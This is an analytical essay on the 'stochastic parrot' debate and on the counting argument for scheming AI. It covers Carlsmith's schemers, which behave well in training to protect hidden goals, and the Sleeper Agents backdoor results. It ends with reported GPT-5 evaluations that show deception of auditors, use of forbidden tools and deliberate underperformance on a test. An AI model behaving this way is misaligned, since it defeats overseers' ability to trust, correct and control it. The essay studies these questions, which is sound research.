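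The psychologist Gary Marcus, who defended the study, answered that we are entitled to expect machines to do things that people can't. A few lines of ordinary code solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. The claim that language models are too unreliable to carry out long procedures unaided can be true however badly people do, so pointing to human failures doesn't answer it.

LeCun argued that a system with a small error rate cannot produce long correct work, but people have such an error rate and still produce such work. The Apple study found that models failed at very long puzzles. People can reason and still fail at such puzzles, so these failures do not show that a model cannot reason. They do show that the models of 2025 were unreliable at long procedures when nothing checked their moves.

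## The claim that language models are stochastic parrots

Failures on long puzzles are one reason to doubt that language models think. A more general reason is that they learn from text, so they may use words skilfully without knowing what they mean. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding.

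### The octopus and the parrot

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

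O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, because it doesn't know which things in the world the words refer to. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

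The argument behind the story depends on two definitions. The *form* of language is the part that people can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds. *Meaning* is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things a speaker might use those expressions to get across. To understand "Open the window!" is to work out what the speaker wants, which concerns a window and not only words. The argument then runs:

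1. Meaning connects the forms of language to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the conclusion its name. It described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explained that "stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution, so the label never implied that models repeat their training data word for word. She also said that the metaphor is better taken from the verb "to parrot" than from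 the bird, which undoubtedly has an inner life.

### Only predicting, only calculating

The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* complains that nobody has defined the claim clearly, and argues that it is refuted on some readings and valid on others. People who use the label usually have at least one of these arguments in mind:

| Argument | About language models | The same reasoning about people |
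|---|---|---|
| From training | Training rewarded the model only for predicting words, so it understands nothing. | Natural selection favoured brains only for copying genes, so people understand nothing. |
| From mechanism | The model only does arithmetic, so it understands nothing. | A brain is only neurons firing, so people understand nothing. |
| From data | The model has met only the forms of words, so it cannot know what they mean. | A child has met only the sounds of words, so she cannot know what they mean. |

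People do understand things, so the arguments from training and from mechanism must each rely on a false premise. The argument from training assumes that a system can acquire only the ability its training rewards, but that ability may require others. Brains that understood their surroundings left more copies of their genes, and a network that can multiply will be better at predicting what follows "48,317 × 2,906 =".

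*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives a harder example from a geometry text, where even the surrounding paragraph does not show which point the missing word refers to. Predicting such words well would take some knowledge of geometry. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors but denies that this limits what a finished system can do.

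The argument from mechanism assumes that a whole cannot understand unless its parts do. Humans are a counterexample, because some people understand English although no single neuron does. Bender rejects comparisons between brains and computers, but the counterexample holds even if the two are nothing alike. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she calls it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable, and her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) lists the computational metaphor as a form of dehumanisation.

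Both arguments are refuted. To repair the argument from mechanism, a defender would have to explain why arithmetic rules out understanding but the firing of neurons does not.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle offered such a reason in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book written in English, while people outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He uses the book to look up which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

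One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

The *brain-simulator reply* tests more directly whether Searle has proved too much. Suppose the program reproduces every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If this system doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings without the brain's causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

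This difference is relevant if it is real, but Searle never identified the power that the pipes lack. His main evidence was that it seems absurd for water pipes to understand anything, but neurons look no more capable of understanding. Gottfried Leibniz observed in 1714 that if a thinking machine were as large as a mill, a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm does not settle the matter either, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and the dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or arithmetic.

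Searle granted that the room's answers could be perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This makes their claim easier to check against evidence.

### Contact with the world

Children seem to be a counterexample to the argument from data, since many people think children learn a language just by listening. Bender and Koller cite research against this view. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief contact with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned an object's name from a person who was paying attention to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

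Children therefore fail the method condition for a counterexample. They hear words while seeing the things the words refer to, and they watch other people's eyes to work out what they mean. The argument from data depends on premise 2, which is false of children, so the human parallel doesn't weaken the argument.

Premise 2 is no longer true of most AI systems, though. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings, and they say their argument does not cover systems whose training includes more. For example, a system that also learned from photographs paired with text could learn some meaning. Developers now train many models on images too.

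They also use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this had raised the score of its experimental model R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The company did not give the model any worked solutions to imitate at that stage.

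Bender and Koller discuss a very similar case, a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They say it could not learn what the programs mean, because a program's meaning is how it turns inputs into outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests that specify inputs and the correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to interpret these tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java. A model that has practised by running its own code has seen far more of how programs turn inputs into outputs than one that has only read tests.

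Margaret Mitchell, another author of the parrots paper, has since drawn a similar boundary. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she wrote in 2026 that "AI systems", as distinct from language models, are not stochastic parrots.

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, however, thinks such additions change little. In *🎯🦜* (2026), a line-by-line reading of the definition, he considers a model that can look up whether a train has left the station, and objects that it learns about the train from more text. But a dispatcher in a windowless office also learns where the trains are from text on a screen. The dispatcher has seen trains elsewhere, but so, in a limited way, has a model trained on photographs of them. The argument from data therefore becomes a narrower claim about today's systems, that they have less contact with the world than people do and may misunderstand whatever their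 training and tools do not cover.

One passage in Bender and Koller's paper makes their view harder to test. It concerns programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translations to compare. Bender and Koller admit that if these programs ever matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it would instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it for every task will never count anything a machine does as evidence of understanding.

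*Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It defines language as the totality of texts, and so denies that language needs grounded meaning at all. That may be a useful definition for linguists, but adopting it wouldn't enable the octopus to find a coconut.

### Communicative intent

Bender also argues that people, unlike language models, want to tell each other things. She and Alex Hanna wrote in 2025 that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes this and calls reducing models to stochastic parrots "an insult to people's intelligence".

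The parrots paper suggests testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This test gives the wrong answer for some people. A toddler who asks for a biscuit is not accountable to anyone, and someone who writes an anonymous letter avoids accountability, yet both mean something by their words. A chatbot's lack of accountability is a good reason not to rely on what it says, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks intent.

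Salvaggio compares a language model to a dog, which can go to church but cannot be Catholic. On this view, a model reproduces the outward form of people sharing their thoughts without having a thought it wants to share. I think this may well be true of many models. But Bender and Koller define understanding as working out the *speaker's* intent, so a system with no intents of its own could still understand what people say to it.

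### "And so r u"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied to the label by tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender's interviewers told her about a milder version of this reply, from a philosophy professor who heard that models produce one word after another and joked that he thought that way too. She answered that people always experience form and meaning together, while a model's training data are only sequences of letters. She added that Altman was belittling human beings to make bigger claims for his products.

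Her answer defends the argument from data but not the other two. The retort is a fair reply to those two, because people also produce words by a process whose parts understand nothing. But it doesn't show that models *do* understand. People understand the fluent sentences they produce, but it doesn't follow that everything that produces fluent sentences understands them.

Some defenders of the retort add the premise that anything that talks like a person understands like a person. This proves too much, because it also covers a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. The machine stores every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, all written in advance by programmers. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block said it had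 the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

Block's machine also refutes the claim in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that a system very good at predicting the next token "necessarily" has some sort of understanding, because a big enough lookup table would predict just as well without understanding anything.

Nobody could build such a table. If the judge had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10<sup>90</sup> entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bender and Koller similarly say that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. A model with a trillion parameters stores only 10<sup>12</sup> numbers. If it can discuss new subjects sensibly for an hour, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Researchers have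 to examine the inside of the model to find out what it is doing.

### Planning a rhyme

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers. They broke the network's activity down into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced which features influenced which others. They then switched features on or off to see whether the output changed as expected.

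In one experiment, the model was given a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found the feature for "rabbit" active before the model had written any of the second line. If the model chose each word only to fit the words before it, the rhyme would not affect its choices until the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

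In another experiment, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the trace included an intermediate step for "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

These experiments are good evidence against the description "haphazardly stitching", at least for these prompts, and they show that a system can plan ahead while producing one word at a time. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how typical the examples are. The experiments bear less directly on the argument from data, because a feature for "rabbit" that helps with rhymes may have no connection to actual rabbits.

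*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests what it calls the *strong stochastic parrot hypothesis*, the claim that word co-occurrences, surface grammar and similar patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. It uses tasks that resemble invented languages, so that a model can rely less on familiar phrases. The paper interprets the results as evidence of abstraction based on meaning, and says they make explanations based only on superficial patterns harder to maintain.

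### New mathematics

Bender said in her interview that a language model always works with "what's a likely next word", and that its output is true or useful only "by chance". She also told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". This restates the argument from data when it is about the meanings of words. It would prove too much if it were applied to new results, because human mathematicians also prove theorems that nobody has taught them.

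On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reported that the model had used ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

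Six months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to *n* stays very close to a simple estimate, with an error not much larger than √*n*. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. (He had to add a note explaining that the title was a joke, after readers accused him of insulting the models.)

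Chance cannot explain a proof like this. A checker only rejects bad lines, and random guessing would never produce 17 million lines that work. The results therefore count heavily against the strong parrot hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the models for months, and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. His guidance limits what the Riemann proof shows about models working unaided, but models that only produced plausible nonsense would not have been much use to him.

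Mathematics is a weaker test of the argument from data. Lean checks a proof purely by its form, so a system can get further in mathematics than in any other subject without knowing what words refer to in the world.

Some mathematicians also complain about a lack of understanding here, but they mean human understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof "or even to understand" it. The parrots paper raises a similar concern about text for which no one is accountable. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must give people insight. They may be right about what mathematicians should value, but their argument gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true or that the models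 helped to establish it.

### Parrots can be dangerous

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about harm, though some people infer from the label that language models pose no serious threat, because a parrot cannot plot against anyone. The paper warns that models can amplify the prejudices in their training data, and that extremists could use them to fill recruitment forums with invented supporters. It also describes the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

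If a system that understands nothing could do no great harm, viruses would be harmless. A chess program pursues checkmate very effectively against an opponent, whether or not it understands chess, so it doesn't help to reply that a system needs understanding to pursue a goal against resistance. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that when a model works as an agent, predicting the next token can amount to choosing actions. The danger then depends on which actions the model chooses.

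*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that the parrot metaphor might weaken the demand for regulation. Bender would probably not welcome that result. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), she and Nanna Inie recommend describing systems by what people build and use them for, and avoiding metaphors that suggest the systems think. Someone who follows this advice can still worry about a system that people use to run a power station.

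Evidence that language models are not stochastic parrots would not show that they are dangerous either. A doctor who understands poisons is usually safer to be around than someone who does not. Understanding makes a system more capable of both helping and harming people, and we cannot tell which it will do from a trace of how it plans a rhyme.

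## The counting argument for deceptive AI

A model that understands its situation could behave well in training for the wrong reason. Suppose it wants to fill the world with paperclips and works out that its developers would change this goal if they noticed it. It could do whatever earns high marks, keep the goal, and act on it once nobody can stop it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a *schemer*. He put the probability that ordinary training would produce one at about 25%, assuming that developers train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme, and said the number came from his gut. He concluded that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument.

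### Why schemers might outnumber the rest

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the period over which training gives it an incentive to do well. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could score highly:

- a "training saint", which wants gold coins
- a reward seeker, which wants the reward itself
- a model that wants something closely tied to the coins, such as round gold things, when coins are the only round gold things in the training data
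- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins because this will help it gain power later

The *strict counting argument* then runs:

1. Models that do not scheme need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and still get high reward.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
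4. So, other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming would work, which Carlsmith doubts. Gradient descent keeps changing a model while it schemes, and may change the goal the model is trying to protect. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. By the end he might be obsessed with bricks, or at least prefer different charities.

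Carlsmith does not rely on the strict argument. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but people still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith makes the same point with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals. Then a hundred extra steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million.

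Carlsmith bases his concern on a *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward. Without a further reason to think training won't select a schemer, the possibility that it will deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls this argument "unprincipled and informal".

### The same argument about overfitting

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parallel argument about *overfitting*, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new data. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything there. More possible networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect gradient descent to produce one that overfits.

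*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) counts the functions that could fit the training data of a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998, so the number of functions from problems to answers is 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions give the right answer to all of them. A function picked at random from these would get only about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining problems right, but the real network generalised to problems it had not seen.

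The parallel argument also implies that bigger networks will do worse, because they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better.

Networks can compute the bad functions, so the count can't exclude them as impossible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training "poisoned" networks, which they rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of examples. In one experiment, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the poisoned networks classified almost all the training data correctly but scored below 53% on new data. A normally trained network scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks usually had parameter values similar to those of the normal one. Ordinary training with gradient descent therefore avoids bad solutions even though they are often nearby.

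Before deep learning took off, many experts wrongly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated overfitting with curves that pass through every data point and swing wildly in between.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails in the same way, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

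### Bertrand's chords

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example in 1889. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely a random *chord*, a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

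- **Choose two random endpoints.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- **Choose a random point on a radius**, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
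- **Choose a random point inside the circle** as the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if this point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each way of counting treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't determine which set to use. Counting AI systems has the same problem. If we count possible goals, nearly all high-scoring models are schemers, but if we count Carlsmith's four kinds of model, only one in four is.

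Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference. They say it works for coins and dice only because people design them that way. Carlsmith replied that they offered no alternative. Suppose we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. It seems reasonable to give any given resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die.

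One could try to save the principle by applying it only to causes and not to their effects, as the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes. If a model's goal causes its behaviour, we could then count goals but not functions, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope answer that a network may have no separate goal that drives everything else, only a collection of learned habits that people describe as pursuing a goal. Carlsmith replies that some goals do explain behaviour, as when he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there. This seems right about people, and it may become right about AI agents that make long plans. But even if goals explain behaviour, it does not follow that every goal is equally likely.

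The dispute resumed in May 2026, when a writer on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's chords to criticise confident predictions about the goals of superintelligent AI. One commenter objected that the criticism would work against any use of probability in a new situation, so it proved too much itself. Another argued that although nobody knows the right way to count goals, almost any reasonable way makes friendly ones a tiny minority.

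The writer replied to the first objection that the post made only the weaker claim that counting is a poor source of probabilities and leads to overconfidence. The writer agreed that counting provides some evidence, but said it provides less the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. The writer answered the second objection with an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce something with legs. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because evolution selected for legs.

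The first commenter's objection works against the claim that an estimate is worthless whenever there are several ways to count. If that were true, we couldn't even say that Snodgrass is probably innocent, since we could also divide the possibilities into "he did it" and "he didn't". But the objection doesn't work against the weaker claim, because we know much more about how gradient descent selects a network than about how someone in the town became the murderer.

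### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that counting gives the right answer about overfitting if we count programs instead of functions. Several programs can compute the same function, and a short program can be completed in more ways than a long one.

Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and we pick a 100-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. A program can fit the data by drawing the line, which takes 20 bits, or by memorising each point, which takes 50 bits. If it memorises the points, the remaining 50 bits determine its predictions elsewhere.

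| | Draw the line | Memorise the points |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the rule needs | 20 | 50 |
| Bits left over | 80 | 50 |
| What the leftover bits do | Nothing | Set the predictions for new points |
| Number of functions | 1 | up to 2<sup>50</sup> |
| Number of programs | 2<sup>80</sup> | 2<sup>50</sup> |

Functions that memorise outnumber the line by up to 2<sup>50</sup> to 1, but programs that compute the line outnumber programs that memorise by 2<sup>30</sup> to 1, or about a billion to 1. The second ratio stays the same for all longer programs, because each extra bit doubles both counts. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will find simple rules and generalise, as they do, so the overfitting parallel does not refute this version of the argument.

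Hubinger then applied the method to scheming. He assumed that an honest model and a schemer have the same knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in their goals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the goal the developers intend takes 30 bits to specify. Specifying that a model has *some* long-term goal takes 20 bits, and specifying which one takes another 25. Any particular scheming goal then takes 45 bits, so the intended goal has 2<sup>15</sup> times as many programs as it does. But there are 2<sup>25</sup> scheming goals, so together they have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as many programs as the intended goal. In general, schemers outnumber honest models if it takes fewer bits to specify that a model has some long-term goal than to specify the intended goal.

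Hubinger worries about deception because neural networks don't overfit. If training favors simple patterns that fit a lot of data, it may also favor deception, which he regards as a simple strategy that scores well on every task.

Another commenter noticed that this calculation includes only one successful goal that does not involve scheming. There might be many, such as pursuing things closely correlated with reward. If there were 2<sup>12</sup> such goals in the example above, each taking 30 bits, they would together outweigh the schemers by 4 to 1. Hubinger agreed that he had simplified.

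Belrose objected that neural networks are not random computer programs, and that favouring short programs is hardly a form of indifference. Hubinger answered that this preference follows from treating 0 and 1 as equally likely at every bit. He would prefer to count settings of a network's actual parameters, but admitted that nobody understands these well enough to do so effectively. His version therefore avoids proving too much, but relies on a premise about networks that nobody has established.

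### What a test can reveal

Zack Davis's review of Belrose and Pope's post on LessWrong at first gave its central point a "very grudging +9". The argument that training will probably instil the wrong goal, because many goals fit the training data, seemed to imply that networks cannot generalise. Davis lowered the score to +1 after reading a comment by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes.

Byrnes argued that once a model is able to scheme, *every* goal fits the training data. Whatever the goal, such a model can best achieve it by giving the right answers until training is over. So collecting more training data does not help rule out bad goals.

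Davis still thought counting was the wrong way to reason about what networks learn. Counting works for lottery tickets because each ticket has the same chance of winning. But if a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every number between 0 and 1 would be a wrong estimate.

Davis's main example was CoinRun, a simple video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The player learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it elsewhere. But putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The player then learned the intended rule, even though a vast number of strange rules would have fitted those levels equally well.

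A defender of the counting argument replied that even if more likely goals are given more weight, unwanted goals will still vastly outweigh wanted ones. Davis asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out everything that deep learning already does well. For instance, chatbots follow instructions in other languages even when the examples used to train them to do so were in English.

Byrnes answered that the CoinRun player could not scheme. Moving the coin exposes a player that has only learned to run right, but a schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was. Scheming differs from overfitting in the same relevant way. Networks that overfit fail on new test examples, so good test results show that a network has not overfitted, but they do not rule out scheming, because a schemer would pass the same tests.

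However, the difference protects the counting argument only for models that already understand their situation and have long-term goals. Byrnes himself said that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is not yet an option. Carlsmith notes that before that point, a model has to earn its reward without scheming, so early training probably pushes it towards the intended goal or something similar. Once scheming became an option, gradient descent would start from that goal rather than a random one.

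### Bob's dinner

Carlsmith accepted that the hazy argument would have led people to expect overfitting, but he did not think this made the argument unreasonable. In his example, Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If he was equally likely to choose any of them, the probability that he had Chinese food is 1,000 in 1,101, or 91%. Carlsmith said only that the probability should be "hefty", because Bob may have a favourite cuisine.

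Now suppose Bob played golf last week in a town with 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted that he went to the cinema, but we would learn little from that mistake about his choice of dinner. We would learn more if he had sought out a Mexican restaurant in another city where most restaurants were Chinese, because that would be evidence about his taste in food.

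Belrose and Pope therefore need to show that whatever leads gradient descent away from overfitting also leads it away from schemers. Carlsmith asked what preference could do both. It cannot simply be a preference for models that act the same way in training and in tests, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

The strict argument is *refuted*, because a larger number of possible schemers doesn't make scheming more likely without an account of how training selects among models. The hazy argument is *weakened*. It gives a reason to take scheming seriously, but by itself it hardly supports a figure such as 25%. Carlsmith agrees that it matters less as evidence about training accumulates. If we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese, he says, the number of Chinese restaurants should no longer have much effect on our guess about where Bob will eat.

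### Measuring the preference for simple functions

Researchers have begun to measure which functions neural networks are biased toward. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a task small enough to study in detail. Their networks answered "yes" or "no" to every possible string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The researchers measured each function's complexity by how well a standard method could compress its list of 128 answers.

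They first set a network's parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of possible functions, but it also roughly halved the probability of getting any particular one. As a result, random networks computed simple functions about as often as complex ones.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the 64 training answers. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test, as the counting argument predicts. The networks did much better when the correct function was simple.

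To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The altered networks still heavily favoured simple functions, with the simplest about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. But this did not offset the enormous number of complex functions, and the networks generalised significantly worse. Since a large enough number of alternatives can outweigh even a strong bias, showing that training has *some* bias against schemers would not be enough to answer the counting argument.

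Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied larger networks in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimated the chance that randomly chosen parameters land in a region around a trained network where every setting behaves almost identically. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance was 1 in 10^360,000,000. Training doesn't find such a model by luck, but the size of the regions may still affect which solution it finds.

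Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region of parameter space, so randomly chosen parameters would land there less often. This fits the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that networks generalise mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space. However, the poisoned network's region was larger for much of training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit. Scherlis and Belrose caution that they do not know how close their estimates are to the true values, and that no specific version of the hypothesis has enough evidence yet.

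If the hypothesis is correct, a kind of counting does work, as long as we count parameter settings. Belrose would not call it a counting argument, because the probabilities come from how developers actually set a network's starting parameters, not from a principle of indifference. Applying it to scheming would mean comparing how much of parameter space schemers and honest models occupy, which neither study did. Scherlis and Belrose only hope that their method will one day help detect scheming.

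### Are schemers simpler?

If neural networks tend to learn simple functions, it matters whether schemers are simple. One argument that they are is that schemers can have many different long-term goals, so gradient descent can produce a schemer with whichever is simplest. An honest model's goal can't vary so freely.

Carlsmith thinks the advantage schemers get from having simpler goals is probably tiny. A schemer that pretends to be honest needs the concept of honesty as much as an honest model does, so it doesn't save any parameters on that concept by having a different goal. It could save them only in how it marks one of its concepts as its goal. Suppose a model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts. Labels of 50 bits are enough to tell them all apart, so if each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 of the trillion parameters in a large model.

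On Hubinger's way of counting, however, each bit that a goal saves doubles the number of programs with that goal. Saving 50 bits would favour the schemer by 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a million billion, to one. How much this matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so only because a simpler model has parameters to spare for other work, saving 50 bits will hardly matter, but if training resembles picking a program at random, it could decide the outcome.

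Carlsmith points out that such a strong preference for simple goals would have odd consequences. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect a model trained to collect gold coins to end up with that goal, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. He finds this hard to believe.

Scheming also has disadvantages. Carlsmith notes that schemers have to do extra reasoning, for instance about when to stop pretending, which takes time and perhaps more parameters. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thinks the difference might be too small to matter.

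Belrose and Pope also offered a parallel to the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could give the same answer to every new question, which is very simple, so a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting. This parallel is weaker than their first because, as Carlsmith replied, the network as a whole would not be simple. It would need a rule that fits all the training data and a way to tell when to switch to the constant answer.

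### Signs of scheming in real models

Hubinger said he would rather rely on experiments than on theory, and cited *Sleeper Agents*, a paper he and his colleagues had published. They trained models to behave badly only in certain conditions, then tried to remove that behaviour with safety training. This worked on small models but not on large ones. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which remained deceptive throughout the safety training.

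The researcher Alex Turner objected that the team had put the deception there on purpose. Deception that arises by itself, as a means to some other goal, might be easier or harder to train away. The experiment counts against the hope that ordinary safety training would remove any scheming that arose. But it doesn't measure how often scheming arises, which the counting argument is meant to predict.

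Tests of ordinary models bear on this more directly. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived in several ways, though less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to hide a breach of regulations, or used tools it had promised never to use. It also sometimes did badly in a test on purpose, to keep abilities it would need for a long-term goal.

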